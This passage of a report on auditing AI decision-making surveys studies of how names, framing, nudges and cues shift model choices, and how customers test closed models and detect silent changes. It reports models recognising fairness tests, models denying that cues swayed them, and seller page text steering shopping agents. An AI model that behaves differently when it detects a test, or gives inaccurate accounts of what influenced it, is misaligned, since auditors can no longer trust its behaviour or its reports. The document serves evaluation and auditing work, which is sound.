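| Lending | 0.042 | 0.132 |
| Triage | 0.026 | 0.232 |

The aid study had reported effects of 0.090 rating points and 0.067 rank positions. The rating tests were sensitive enough to exclude an effect of that size in all three domains, but the ranking tests in lending and triage were not. For hiring, Vohra and Ravikiran enlarged the ranking sample from 150 to 750 sets of four candidates, and an equivalence test then limited any Black-White difference to 0.052 positions. They report this extension separately because they decided on it after seeing the first estimate.

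They also planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings, to see whether their analysis would recover them.

| Planted | Recovered (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 (−0.12 to 0.17) |
| 0.10 | 0.08 (−0.07 to 0.22) |
| 0.25 | 0.19 (0.14 to 0.25) |
| 0.50 | 0.48 (0.33 to 0.62) |

The analysis could distinguish only the two larger disparities from zero, and the disputed effects are closer in size to the smaller ones. Planting a disparity in the rankings tests the statistics but not whether the models detected the names, and the researchers did not measure that. Yang and colleagues did run such a check by asking "Is this patient male?" after swapping the patient's gender. The smaller model's answer flipped 87% of the time.

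#### Effects of the test itself

Candidates listed first gained 0.11 rank positions, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.18. This effect was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect on the same outcome. The interval for the difference between the two effects includes zero, so the data support the claim that position mattered about as much as any demographic factor. The paper draws a stronger conclusion, that audit verdicts reflect the audit's construction more than demographic bias.

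The models also recognised the transparent tests. In a separate session, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model its earlier prompt and asked what the request was for. The models identified every transparent ranking as a fairness test when given a list of possible purposes, and 89% of the rankings when answering in their own words. They also tied all four candidates every time, but they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. Ties between otherwise identical applications therefore don't show whether the models were hiding a racial preference.

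When models chose from a list of purposes, they labelled 70% of the disguised rankings as fairness tests, but also 74% of the placebo rankings, which contained no demographic contrast. When they answered in their own words, they mentioned fairness or bias for only 2% of the disguised rankings and 5% of the placebos. Including fairness on the list evidently prompted the answer, so a lender that wants to know whether a model recognises its test should ask an open question.

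One apparent effect came from a mistake in the test design. When the researchers reworded the rating instructions, applications with Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower than those with White names. The schedule for assigning names had repeated in a pattern that paired each application with only some of the names, and the applications given Black names happened to be weaker. Under the original wording, they had averaged 2.96, compared with 3.39 for those given White names. When the researchers compared the same applications, the effect was −0.01, and a new run with balanced assignments gave +0.01.

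#### Limits

Names were the only signal of race and gender, and the results may not hold when the signal is dialect, photographs or explicit statements. Each domain had only 12 synthetic applications. The models ran at a temperature of zero with reasoning switched off, except for Gemini, whose provider doesn't allow that. In a small exploratory rerun of two models with reasoning on, the rating advantage for Black applicants in hiring shrank from 0.075 to 0.009 points. The equivalence bounds leave out variation between runs, so they are somewhat too narrow. Unlike earlier side-by-side audits, the rankings allowed ties, and part of the reversal in those audits may come from forcing models to rank equal candidates.

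### When relabelling the options changes the answer

If a test's cases are badly balanced, a model's preference for a label can look like a moral preference. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) had models choose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) repeated the experiment on Llama 2 7B, a small open model. When the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" were replaced with "(A)" and "(B)" in the same 50,000 scenarios, almost all of the model's apparent preferences reversed.

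With the new labels, the model chose (B) nearly every time it gave a valid answer. That alone should not have produced any moral preference, so Oh and Demberg checked how the original study had generated its scenarios. When a scenario had a larger and a smaller group, choosing Case 1, the first option, saved the larger group about 75% of the time. A model would therefore appear to prefer saving more people if it always picked the first option, or fewer if it always picked the second.

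After the scenarios were rebuilt so that each attribute appeared equally often in both positions, some larger models showed fairly consistent preferences, such as saving humans over pets. But Llama 3.1 70B still changed 20% of its answers when the labels changed, and it gave the same answer under all 16 versions of the prompt in only 13% of scenarios. Part of this variation is ordinary noise, because the models ran at a temperature of 0.6, and the comparison includes no identical reruns to measure that noise. The models are also old, so the percentages matter less than how the error arose.

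Oh and Demberg discarded invalid answers, which made up about a fifth of the replies when they repeated the original experiment. Discarding them can hide an effect, because a factor may change how often they occur. In Himmelreich's trolley test, GPT-4o gave no clear answer in 69% of runs when he asked "Should I pull the lever?", but nearly always answered yes when he asked whether pulling it was morally permissible. A lender should therefore count refusals and unreadable answers as a separate outcome.

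### A checklist for the lender

Before it accepts a row of the profile, the lender should be able to answer yes to five questions:

- Did it test several answer formats, including the one that its live system will use?
- Did it plant an effect about as large as the tolerance, and did the analysis recover it?
- Does the row state the detection floor, next to noise floors from the same files under both versions of the prompt?
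- Did it rotate the order and labels of the options, and run the versions in random order?
- Did the groups that it compares have the same applications? A quick check is to average the original model scores of each group's files before any name changes. If the averages differ, the lender should reassign the names and run the test again.

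## What profiles measured so far show, by type of decision

Researchers have measured parts of sensitivity profiles for shopping, hiring, investment advice, medical triage and moral dilemmas, though they seldom use that name. Each group measures influence differently, so 30% in one study can indicate a weaker influence than 10% in another.

### Shopping

The most detailed measurements concern shopping. ABxLab, the testbed behind *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, edits web pages before an AI agent reads them. The agent is given two product pages in separate tabs and told to put the best product in the cart. The researchers combined 50 pairs of products with ten short nudges, such as "This product is a best seller!" or "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", and put each nudge on the first product, the second or neither, for 1,500 trials per model. They tested 17 models, the newest from 2025, and split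 the same 1,500 choices among 30 people. They then repeated the test on pairs with equal ratings, and again on those pairs with equal prices as well. Including some smaller experiments, they ran more than 80,000 trials.

The table shows six of the models.

| Chooser | Higher rating | Lower price, equal ratings | Nudge, original pairs | Nudge, equal ratings | Nudge, equal ratings and prices | Seen first, equal ratings and prices |
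|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62 | 76 | 13 | 22 | 53 | −5 |
| o3 | 78 | 83 | 8 | 19 | 48 | −4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47 | 20 | 37 | 44 | 56 | −24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49 | 75 | 31 | 37 | 56 | −47 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65 | 93 | 1 | 2 | 10 | −13 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 3 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 93 |
| People | 5 | n/a | 10 | n/a | n/a | n/a |

Each figure is the gap, in percentage points, between how often the chooser took the product with the feature and how often it took the other one. A gap of 53 points means it took the product with the feature about 77% of the time and the other about 23%. Because each nudge appeared on both products in turn, the nudged product would have been chosen half the time without it. The nudge's average effect, as a sensitivity profile defines it, was therefore about 27 points.

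In the GPT-5 row, the model mostly bought the higher-rated product. When the ratings were equal, it mostly bought the cheaper one, and when the prices were equal too, it relied heavily on the nudge. The nudge effect rose from 13 points to 22 with equal ratings, and to 53 once prices were also equal. The first rise is hard to interpret because the pairs with equal ratings were different products. The second is easier to interpret because the researchers kept the same pairs and changed only the prices. A profile with a single row for "nudges" would mislead anyone who didn't know how closely matched the products were.

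Whether 53 points is too much depends on the nudge. The three strongest were a line calling the product the top pick of the review site Wirecutter, the "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" offer, and the best-seller claim. Two items for the price of one is a real reason to buy. A genuine Wirecutter recommendation is good evidence of quality, and even weak evidence should settle a choice between otherwise equal products. But sellers write their own product pages and can add such a line even if it is false. A company that wants an agent to buy its supplies should therefore set separate rules for claims the agent can verify and claims it can't.

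#### Are agents more easily swayed than people?

People responded much less than most models did. The effect was 4 points for order, 5 for a higher rating, 9 for a lower price and 10 for nudges. Only the nudge effect was statistically significant. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* concludes that agents are often three to ten times as susceptible as people, or more.

That comparison is better supported for ratings than for nudges. The 30 people saw only the original pairs, so there is no human figure to compare with GPT-5's 53 points. On the original pairs, nine of the 17 models responded less to nudges than people did, and only five responded at least three times as much. For ratings, 15 of the 17 models responded at least three times as much as people did. But the human effect of 5 points was indistinguishable from zero, so any multiple of it is unreliable.

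Ratings are also a fair reason to choose. The instruction asked only for the best product, and a shopper with little else to go on would look at the ratings. The researchers point out that customer ratings often track objective quality poorly. A stronger criticism is that the models' response barely grew with the size of the difference. In a follow-up test, being cheaper raised a product's chances of being chosen, but being much cheaper added little more, whereas a sensible buyer would care more about saving $50 than $2.

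Averaging over people who decide differently also makes the human figures smaller. Suppose that 16 of the 30 people always buy the higher-rated product, 14 always buy the cheaper one, and the higher-rated product always costs more. Each person follows a rigid rule, yet the average effect of a higher rating is only 16/30 − 14/30, or about 7 percentage points. A model run 1,500 times is closer to one person with one rule. The gap between the human and model figures therefore doesn't show that each person was harder to sway than the model. It still matters for delegation, because an agent that replaces many buyers replaces their varied rules with a single one.

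#### Stated preferences

For six models, the researchers added a sentence about the user. Saying that the user distrusts expert recommendations almost eliminated the nudge effect. When the sentence said that the user values them highly, the models almost always chose the nudged product, and ratings and prices mostly stopped mattering. Sentences about price and ratings had similar effects. The models treated a preference as almost all-or-nothing, whereas a human assistant would probably have given it some extra weight.

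A profile measured without a stated preference is therefore a poor guide to how the same agent will decide once a user states one. Similarly, if the lender from the earlier examples adds "pay attention to gaps in employment" to its instructions, intending a small adjustment, the model might start to decline nearly everyone with a gap. After such an edit, the lender should rerun at least the rows for income and employment.

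#### A game with a known payoff

In experiments published in June 2026, Cherep and colleagues compared 14 models with people under several nudges. They used a game because nobody can say for certain which product in a shop is best. In the game, each column of a table is a basket and each row is a type of prize. The values start out hidden, and the player reveals them one at a time, losing points for each one, then picks a basket and earns its points.

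| Nudge | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| A basket offered as the default | 88% took it, up from 51% without a default | Four models took it every time |
| A random basket suggested before the first choice | 35% took it | Eight models took it significantly more often |
| A random basket suggested after the first choice | 25% took it | Many took it 42 to 77% of the time, two only 7% and 13% |
| A highlighted row that wasn't the most informative | 57% looked there first | Eight models did so 83 to 100% of the time |

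Responses to the random suggestions are the clearest evidence of a fault, because the suggested basket was no better than any other. The default basket, in contrast, came from a simple heuristic, so accepting it was usually a good choice. The default raised people's average earnings from 161 to 175 points, and nearly all the models also earned between 175 and 179. An evaluation based on earnings alone would have rated a model that always accepts the default as highly as a person who checks first.

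The strongest reasoning models, o3, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, did not differ significantly from people under any of these nudges. That result depends on the reasoning effort setting. At minimum effort, GPT-5 took the default 99% of the time and the early suggestion 64% of the time. At medium effort, it took the default less often than people did. An organisation may want to lower the reasoning effort after testing to save money and time, but that would invalidate the profile.

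### Judgments on cases

Decisions about people and investments usually come with written criteria, so they leave less room for taste than purchases do. *When Names Change Verdicts* used the ICE-Guard framework to measure how irrelevant details affect these decisions across 11 models and ten fields. Each vignette, a short invented case, has two versions that differ in a name or other demographic detail, the prestige of a source (authority), or positive versus negative wording (framing). The table gives flip rates over all the models, with 95% intervals in brackets.

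| Field | Demographic | Authority | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 4.7% (2.0 to 10.5) | 22.6% (15.7 to 31.5) | 20.4% (13.9 to 28.9) |
| Hiring | 2.7% (0.9 to 7.7) | 10.9% (6.4 to 18.1) | 4.5% (2.0 to 10.2) |
| Lending | 0.0% (0.0 to 3.4) | 3.6% (1.4 to 9.0) | 3.7% (1.4 to 9.1) |
| Education | 0.0% (0.0 to 3.4) | 0.9% (0.2 to 5.0) | 0.0% (0.0 to 3.4) |
| Mean of all ten fields | 2.2% | 5.8% | 5.0% |

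The paper's main finding is that authority and framing sway models more than names do. But the averages, 5.8% for authority and 5.0% for framing, are hardly above the paper's noise baseline of 5%, which the researchers estimated from 300 control pairs that differed only in punctuation or a synonym. Finance accounts for about two-fifths of each average. Without it, they fall to 3.9% and 3.3%.

Only three of the 30 combinations of field and change have intervals entirely above 5%: authority and framing in finance, and authority in hiring. The hiring result is the weakest, with about 12 flips in 110 comparisons. Noise of 5% would produce at least that many flips about 0.9% of the time, which is too often for the result to pass a Benjamini-Hochberg correction across the 30 combinations.

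The baseline may also be too high. Pairs that differ in a name contain ordinary noise plus any effect of the name, yet only 2.2% of them flipped, and none did in lending. The true noise in lending could therefore be close to zero, and the 3.6% for authority could be a real effect that is missed because it falls below a 5% threshold.

#### How much the finance result shows

Each model judged only ten vignettes for each combination. If all 11 models judged the same ten, a single vignette that flipped every model's decision would produce a rate of 10%, and two or three could account for the whole finance result. In that case, the intervals would be too narrow, because they treat the 110 comparisons as independent.

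The finance vignettes are also a different kind of test from the others. In one, the buy recommendation comes either from JP Morgan's top-rated analyst or from a retail investor's blog. The company's revenue, margin and growth are the same in both versions, but a professional analyst may know things that the summary leaves out, so it is reasonable for the source to have some effect on the model's decision. The model also had three possible answers, buy, hold or sell, so a slight loss of confidence was enough to change its answer from buy to hold.

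The researchers state that 50 vignettes per combination give 80% power to detect a flip rate of 10%. The correct power against a 5% baseline is 38%, as in the earlier power table, and it is about 7% for the ten vignettes that each model judged. Comparisons between models are therefore more reliable when they combine all the fields. Across all fields, flip rates ranged from 1.1% for GLM-5 to 7.7% for Qwen3-32B. Models from one company can differ a lot, as Claude Opus 4.6 had a rate of 1.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 6.0%.

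Invented cases may understate how often decisions flip. The researchers also built 300 vignettes from real US criminal records and ran them on GPT-5.2. Decisions flipped in 7.5% of pairs for demographic changes, 14% for authority and 16% for framing, compared with 2 to 4% in the invented criminal cases. The comparison isn't exact, because the figures for invented cases cover all 11 models. But GPT-5.2's decisions flipped slightly less often than average on those cases, so the choice of model probably doesn't explain the difference.

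#### Letting a fixed rule decide

*When Names Change Verdicts* also tests a remedy in which the model fills in a form with the facts of the case and a short program makes the decision by applying a fixed rule to the form. In the lending example, good credit earns two points, and stable employment and a low debt burden earn one each. The program approves anyone with at least two points. The form has no field for the applicant's name or the prestige of a reference, so they can affect the result only by changing how the model fills in the form.

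| Model | Flip rate when the model decides | Flip rate when a rule decides |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.7% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.3% | 2.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Mistral Small | 5.7% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.7% | 6.2% |

Flip rates fell for seven of the nine models, stayed the same for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose for GPT-5.2. The researchers suspect that GPT-5.2 filled in the form inconsistently. The evidence for the increase is borderline, because GPT-5.2's 3.7% flip rate comes from only about 11 flips in 300 pairs.

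The rule's effect varied by field. In hiring, it removed every flip, and in finance, it roughly halved them. In education, it added flips. Framing changed none of the decisions when the models decided, but 16.3% of them when the rule did. This is probably because a form forces vague qualities, such as an applicant's fit with a course, into a few categories. A small change in wording can then move an answer into a different category, which changes the rule's decision.

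These comparisons aren't strictly equivalent, because most models judged more vignettes with the form than without it. The study also counted flips without checking whether the decisions were good. A crude rule reduces flips partly by ignoring information, including information that ought to count. A lender that adopts this design should therefore test the relevant rows too, and check that a lower income still lowers the chance of approval by the expected amount. The design looks promising for small loans with clear criteria, and it has the practical advantage that the lender can read the rule.

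### Framing

Published flip rates for framing differ widely, in large part because studies define "flip" and "equivalent wording" differently.

#### Gains and losses

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal claims. They stated the chance of a good outcome in two strictly equivalent ways, for example as an 80% chance of success or a 20% chance of not succeeding. Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" to the proposed action.

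The recommendation changed in 32.4% of comparisons, but it switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63%. Nearly all the changes were to or from "uncertain". In 60% of them, the model went from "uncertain" under the positive wording to "no" under the negative one, and in another 32% it went from "yes" to "uncertain". Random variation doesn't fully explain these changes. In a smaller test of three models, repeated answers to the same wording differed 7.1% of the time, compared with 34.3% for answers to different wordings.

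The same experiment yields a flip rate of 32% or below 1%, depending on which changes count. Neither figure predicts what would happen if the models could answer only "yes" or "no", because every "uncertain" would have to become one or the other. If a lender's model can approve, decline or refer a file to a person, the profile should give all three rates. A wording that never turns an approval into a refusal could still double the number of files that staff have to review.

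Models differed here too, with GPT-4o mini changing its recommendation in 63% of comparisons and the other six models in 22 to 33%. The negative wording raised the models' own risk scores by 0.54 on a five-point scale when the chance of success was 20%, but by only 0.11 when it was 80%.

Stating both probabilities in the prompt lowered the rate of changes on the three models from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the same as for repeated answers. Telling the models to work out the complementary probability themselves lowered it only to 22.8%.

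*Managing LLM Bias in Investing* (2026), a report by James Tait and Brian Pisaneschi for CFA Institute, the association of investment professionals, also found that framing affects models' assessments. They sent each of nine OpenAI models 900 prompts covering ten investment scenarios, with positive and negative wordings of each. One scenario presented the same client figures as either 77% retention or 23% churn, according to EconoTimes' *CFA Study Finds Prompt Framing Alters Some AI Investment Scores* (2026). Framing most strongly and consistently affected assessments of client retention and drawdown (an investment's fall from its peak). Explaining framing bias in the prompt made little difference. Presenting both perspectives helped most. Using a second model to detect and rewrite slanted prompts also helped in most cases, though its success varied with the scenario and the reasoning level.

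Although all ten scenarios concern investments, framing mattered much more in some than in others, so "investment analysis" is too broad to be one decision type. A fund manager would need a separate profile for each kind of assessment, as the lender needs separate profiles for approving loans and setting interest rates.

#### Looser rewordings

*Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an average flip rate of 28.6% on its benchmark FRAGILE, which contains about 24,000 cases covering moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court disputes and conflicts between social roles. The main test used three small open models, whose overall flip rates were 28.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, 21.9% for Mistral 7B and 32.3% for Qwen2.5 7B.

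The researchers changed each case by retelling the scenario in language that appeals to a particular value, attaching a short or long time horizon to the options, or describing one option more vividly. They also ran plain paraphrases for comparison. The table averages their results over the three models.

| Change | Flip rate | Flip rate for paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to a value | 41% | 20% |
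| Time horizon | 30% | 20% |
| Vividness | 13% | 15% |

Paraphrases alone account for about half of the flips in the first row and all of them in the third. The researchers designed every frame to favour the option the model had originally rejected. The rates therefore show how often a deliberate push changes the model's decision, which is closer to a stress test than to the ordinary variation in how people describe a case. *FRAGILE* (2026), the conference listing of the same work, presents the consistent direction of the flips as evidence that framing influences decisions beyond the facts.

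It isn't clear that the rewordings always preserved the facts. In one of the paper's examples, a post with "harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate", and a moderator could reasonably treat those two posts differently. The time horizon had its largest effect in medical triage, where it flipped 55 to 79% of decisions. But triage depends on how soon a patient will suffer harm, so a model that treats "right now" as information about urgency isn't obviously wrong. A language model that rated how well each rewording preserved the facts did give high scores.

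In two commercial models, appeals to a value flipped the most decisions, followed by changes of time horizon and then vivid descriptions. The rates were 31%, 19% and 7% for GPT-4o mini, and 41%, 32% and 16% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Hwang and colleagues also report that a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, flipped about 86% of decisions after each of the three changes. Vividness had no more effect than paraphrasing on the smaller models, so the 86% seems more likely to reflect a measurement fault than a real effect.

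Asking the small models to evaluate the case objectively raised their flip rates to between 51 and 53%. Answers picked by coin toss would flip half the time, so the instruction seems to have made the answers erratic. A method that adjusts the model's internal activations did cut the rates, to between 13 and 21%, but a customer can't use it on a model with closed weights.

### Moral choices under pressure

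The framing studies change how a prompt describes the facts. Blandfort and colleagues kept the description the same and added a cue favouring one side, then repeated the test with the cue reversed. The cues included a user's preference, an emotional appeal, a survey result, a claim about what a helpful assistant would do, and three worked examples. They tested five model families, with and without reasoning, on three sets of questions: whom to save in an emergency, which of two social groups a stereotype fits, and what to do in everyday dilemmas.

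| Questions | Average shift from a cue | Drift when rerun without a cue |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to save | 15.0 points | 1.1 points |
| Social stereotypes | 17.7 points | 1.7 points |
| Everyday dilemmas | 12.3 points | 2.5 points |

These effects are well above the noise. In an extreme case, DeepSeek without reasoning chose one of two age groups 47% of the time. Adding one sentence about which group a helpful and thoughtful assistant would favour changed that to 2% or 95%, depending on the group named. But the questions give a model little other evidence. The stereotype questions normally allow the answer "unknown", which is often correct, but that option was removed to force a choice. A loan file contains far more evidence, so the same cues would probably have less effect.

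A model that looked neutral without a cue was often easier to sway toward one side than the other. This happened in 44% of the neutral cases on whom to save and 39% of those on stereotypes, or 43% and 29% after correction for multiple tests. A lender's model might similarly treat two groups of applicants alike when their files contain no plea from a broker, but respond more to a plea for one group than for the other. Testing the plea separately for each group would show whether it does.

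Second, cues sometimes moved decisions in the opposite direction. This happened in 18% of the significant effects for decisions about whom to save and 11% for those about stereotypes. GPT-5.2 without reasoning accounted for many of these cases. About three-quarters of its significant effects went against the cue, while DeepSeek's almost never did. The models' written reasoning suggests that some treated the cue as pressure to discriminate and overcorrected.

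Blandfort and colleagues also asked the models afterwards whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence them. In 78% of the backfires, the model identified the cue and denied that it had made any difference. Many of those denials could be true of the individual choice. When a cue raises the share of one answer from 57% to 70%, most of the answers in that 70% would have been the same without it, so the effect can be seen only by comparing matched pairs.

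Reasoning cut the effect of social pressure, such as a user's preference or an emotional appeal, by about 65% in decisions about whom to save, but it more than tripled the effect of worked examples both there and on the stereotype questions. The written reasoning suggests that models discounted social pressure on principle but searched the examples for a hidden rule. If a lender includes a few past decisions in its prompt to illustrate its policy, and all the declined applicants happen to be self-employed, a reasoning model may conclude that the lender doesn't lend to self-employed people.

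### One profile per decision type and model?

The studies strongly suggest that a profile measured on one kind of decision can't be used for another. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, the prestige of a source flipped 23% of finance decisions and 4% of lending decisions. In the test by Hwang and colleagues, a changed time horizon flipped 79% of Llama 3.1 8B's triage decisions but 12% of its decisions in moral dilemmas. Cues hardly ever backfired in the everyday dilemmas but often did in the other two sets of questions.

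Models also differ on the same task. When ratings and prices were equal, the nudge effect in ABxLab ranged from about zero to 62 points, depending on the model. An organisation can't measure a model's sensitivity once and adjust for the type of decision, because a model that is more sensitive than others on one task may not be on another. GPT-4o mini, which appears in four of the studies, is an example.

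| Study | Influence | GPT-4o mini | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* | Nudge, equal ratings and prices | 12 points | GPT-4o: 62 points |
| Cherep and colleagues | Default basket | Took it 100% of the time | People: 88% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gain or loss wording | 63% changed | Six other models: 22 to 33% |
| Hwang and colleagues | Appeal to a value | 31% flipped | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite: 41% |

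The same model was among the least responsive to shopping nudges and the most responsive to gain and loss wording. The four studies also differ in their prompts and measures, so the table alone is not enough to establish that the type of decision is responsible. But a model's sensitivity can vary by type of decision within a single study too. When the time horizon changed, Qwen2.5 7B flipped about as often in role conflicts (53%) as in triage (55%), while Mistral 7B flipped 15% of the time in role conflicts and 56% in triage.

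Each model therefore needs at least one profile for each type of decision, and often more. GPT-5's acceptance of defaults depended on its reasoning effort, and a shopping agent's response to nudges depended on one sentence about the user. Both of these are part of the setup, but the similarity of the options also matters, and it varies from case to case even when the setup is fixed.

The list of factors to test does carry over. Prestige, gain and loss wording, defaults, suggestions, stated preferences and worked examples each had a large effect on at least one model in at least one task. Names had little effect in *When Names Change Verdicts* and in the September 2026 audit of hiring, lending and triage, but they are still worth testing for legal reasons.

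These measurements also become outdated quickly. The newest models named in the nudge, authority and framing studies, such as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, date from before mid-2026. The September audit included newer models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra, but it mainly tested names. There is also no clear trend to extrapolate. The strongest reasoning models behaved most like people in the game with baskets, yet GPT-5 was the second most sensitive of the seven models to gain and loss wording.

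## Measuring a model whose weights are closed

A customer can measure every row of a sensitivity profile just by querying the model. But with only query access, the customer can't trace how a factor takes effect inside the model, or check directly that the provider is still running the model they tested.

### Obstacles to testing through a service

If a service returns the probability of each possible next token, a lender can read an applicant's chance of approval from a single query. Otherwise the lender has to estimate that chance from repeated answers, and for an applicant near 50%, even 100 runs leave a standard error of 5 percentage points. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) queried 710 endpoints, each a single model from a single provider, through the gateway OpenRouter. Only 23% returned token probabilities, and only for the 5 to 20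 most likely tokens. The lender can usually manage without token probabilities, since a profile averages over hundreds of files and the estimate for any one applicant doesn't have to be precise. Token probabilities also help less with a model that reasons before it answers. By the time the model writes "approve", its reasoning has usually determined the answer, so the probability may be near 100% in one run and near zero in the next.

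An organisation that runs a model on its own computers can reduce the randomness that remains at temperature zero by using software that stops other requests in the same batch from affecting the result. A customer of a service can't install such software and so still needs to measure the noise floor.

Providers can also add text and settings that the customer never sees. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, its service inserts a special system prompt whenever a customer gives the model a tool, adding 286 tokens for Claude Opus 5.5 in the usual configuration. *API-TAIL* (2026) lists default system prompts, temperature changes and repetition penalties among the choices that honest providers make without documenting them. Testing through the same service as in live use, with the same tools switched on, includes the hidden text in the test. A profile measured in a chat app or through another cloud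 company doesn't cover that setup. Even when testing through the same service, the lender can't vary the hidden text or see when it changes.

Some requests may go to a different model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that many queries flagged by the cybersecurity or biology safeguards go to less capable models, though customers who connect their own software must set up this fallback themselves. Loan files seldom involve these subjects, but medical insurance claims might. The organisation should log which model answered each query and analyse rerouted cases separately.

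Many providers offer pinned versions, which are supposed to stay the same. They may also offer aliases, which they can point to newer models. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists a version of GPT-4o dated 13 May 2024, as well as aliases that OpenAI will point to new security models as it releases them. A profile should name a pinned version, but pinning helps only until the provider retires that version. Customers can also lose access for other reasons, as Anthropic's customers temporarily did with Claude Fable 5. The lender should keep its files, test software and rulings ready so that it can rerun the tests on a successor, preferably while the old version is still available for comparison. It could also keep a profile of a second vendor's model.

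Rate limits, which vary with the customer's usage tier, slow testing. At 50 requests a minute, 12,000 queries take four hours and 240,000 take more than three days. The provider is more likely to change something during a longer test, which makes it more important to run the prompts in random order.

The terms of use may restrict automated testing or the publication of results, so the lender should get written permission for both. Using past applications also raises privacy concerns, because they contain personal data and Anthropic by default requires 30-day data retention for its Fable models. The lender can remove identifying details or invent applications, but invented cases may understate how often decisions flip, as the criminal cases in *When Names Change Verdicts* appeared to do.

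### What a profile costs

The variance-based design for ten factors needs 12,000 queries. If each prompt has 2,000 tokens, about three pages of text, and each answer has 500 tokens, including any reasoning, the test uses 24 million input tokens and 6 million output tokens. The table shows the cost at Anthropic's and OpenAI's list prices. Both companies charge half price for batch processing, in which the customer submits many requests together and waits for the answers. The last column assumes 20 answers to every prompt.

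| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | 12,000 queries | 12,000 in batch | 240,000 in batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $540 | $270 | $5,400 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $432 | $216 | $4,320 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $216 | $108 | $2,160 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2 / $12 | $120 | $60 | $1,200 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $5.40 | $2.70 | $54 |

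The length of the answers affects the cost most. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels of reasoning effort, and if a higher level raised the average answer from 500 tokens to 5,000, the first figure would rise from $540 to $3,240. Batch requests may run on servers configured differently from those that handle live requests, so the lender should run a few hundred files both ways before relying on the discount.

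For short decisions like these, the fees are probably lower than the cost of the staff who write the factors and rule on them. Fees can be much higher for agents. If one task uses a million input tokens, 12,000 tasks on Claude Opus 5.5 would cost $48,000 for input alone at the standard rate. An organisation testing such an agent would have to use a smaller design, such as Morris screening, or reuse text the provider has already processed, which costs much less.

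### Detecting a changed model

A profile describes the model the lender tested, and the provider may change that model without notice. To look for such changes, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the answer's first token. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year of observation, none of them on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

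These changes are only suspected, because nobody outside the providers knows what happened. When the researchers asked about some of them, two providers didn't reply and two declined to give details. A change in the serving software would also trigger the method, even if the model stayed the same. That still matters to a lender, because software faults can affect answers. In 2025, infrastructure bugs degraded some of Claude's responses for weeks before anyone detected them, and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

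Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models with publicly available weights. Open weights protect customers from silent changes only if the customers run the model themselves.

#### Near ties as an alarm

Most endpoints don't return token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the answers. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first in the answer.

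The formula for the approval probability shows why near ties are useful for detecting changes to a model. Suppose an update raises one token's score by 0.05 relative to another. If the two were tied, the probability of the first token rises from 50% to 51% at a temperature of 1, but to 99% at a temperature of 0.01. If one token was already far ahead, the same update has no visible effect at a low temperature.

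To find border inputs, the researchers sent very short random prompts three times each at a temperature of zero, and kept those for which the first word of the answer varied. They found at least one border input on 78% of 131 endpoints. In a separate trial, they collected 50 reference answers to each of up to five border inputs per endpoint, then sent each input three times a day. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints showed a lasting change. One of these changes matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model.

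Hourly checks would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year, although the sample consisted of cheap endpoints. In tests on small open models with known alterations, the method scored 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The next-best text-only method scored 0.61 at a similar cost. Border inputs don't work if a service hides the model's reasoning and customers can't turn the reasoning off, because they then can't see the first word the model generates.

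#### Sentinel cases

A border input shows that something changed, but not whether loan decisions did. To check the decisions, the lender needs sentinel cases, a small fixed set of applications that it reruns regularly. Most should be borderline, because an update will change those decisions first. The set should also include a few clear approvals and refusals to catch gross failures.

Suppose the lender picks 40 borderline files and runs each one 50 times when it measures the profile, then 5 times every day. If it sets the alarm threshold so that chance alone would trigger it less than once in a thousand checks, it can expect about one false alarm every three years. With one day's answers, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-percentage-point shift in the files' average approval rate. With a week's answers pooled, it would have the same chance of detecting a 7-point shift. If a fifth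 of all applications are borderline and the other decisions stay the same, a 15-point shift among borderline applications changes the overall approval rate by 3 points. With the assumed prompt and answer lengths, the 73,000 queries a year would cost about $660 on Claude Opus 5.5 in batch mode.

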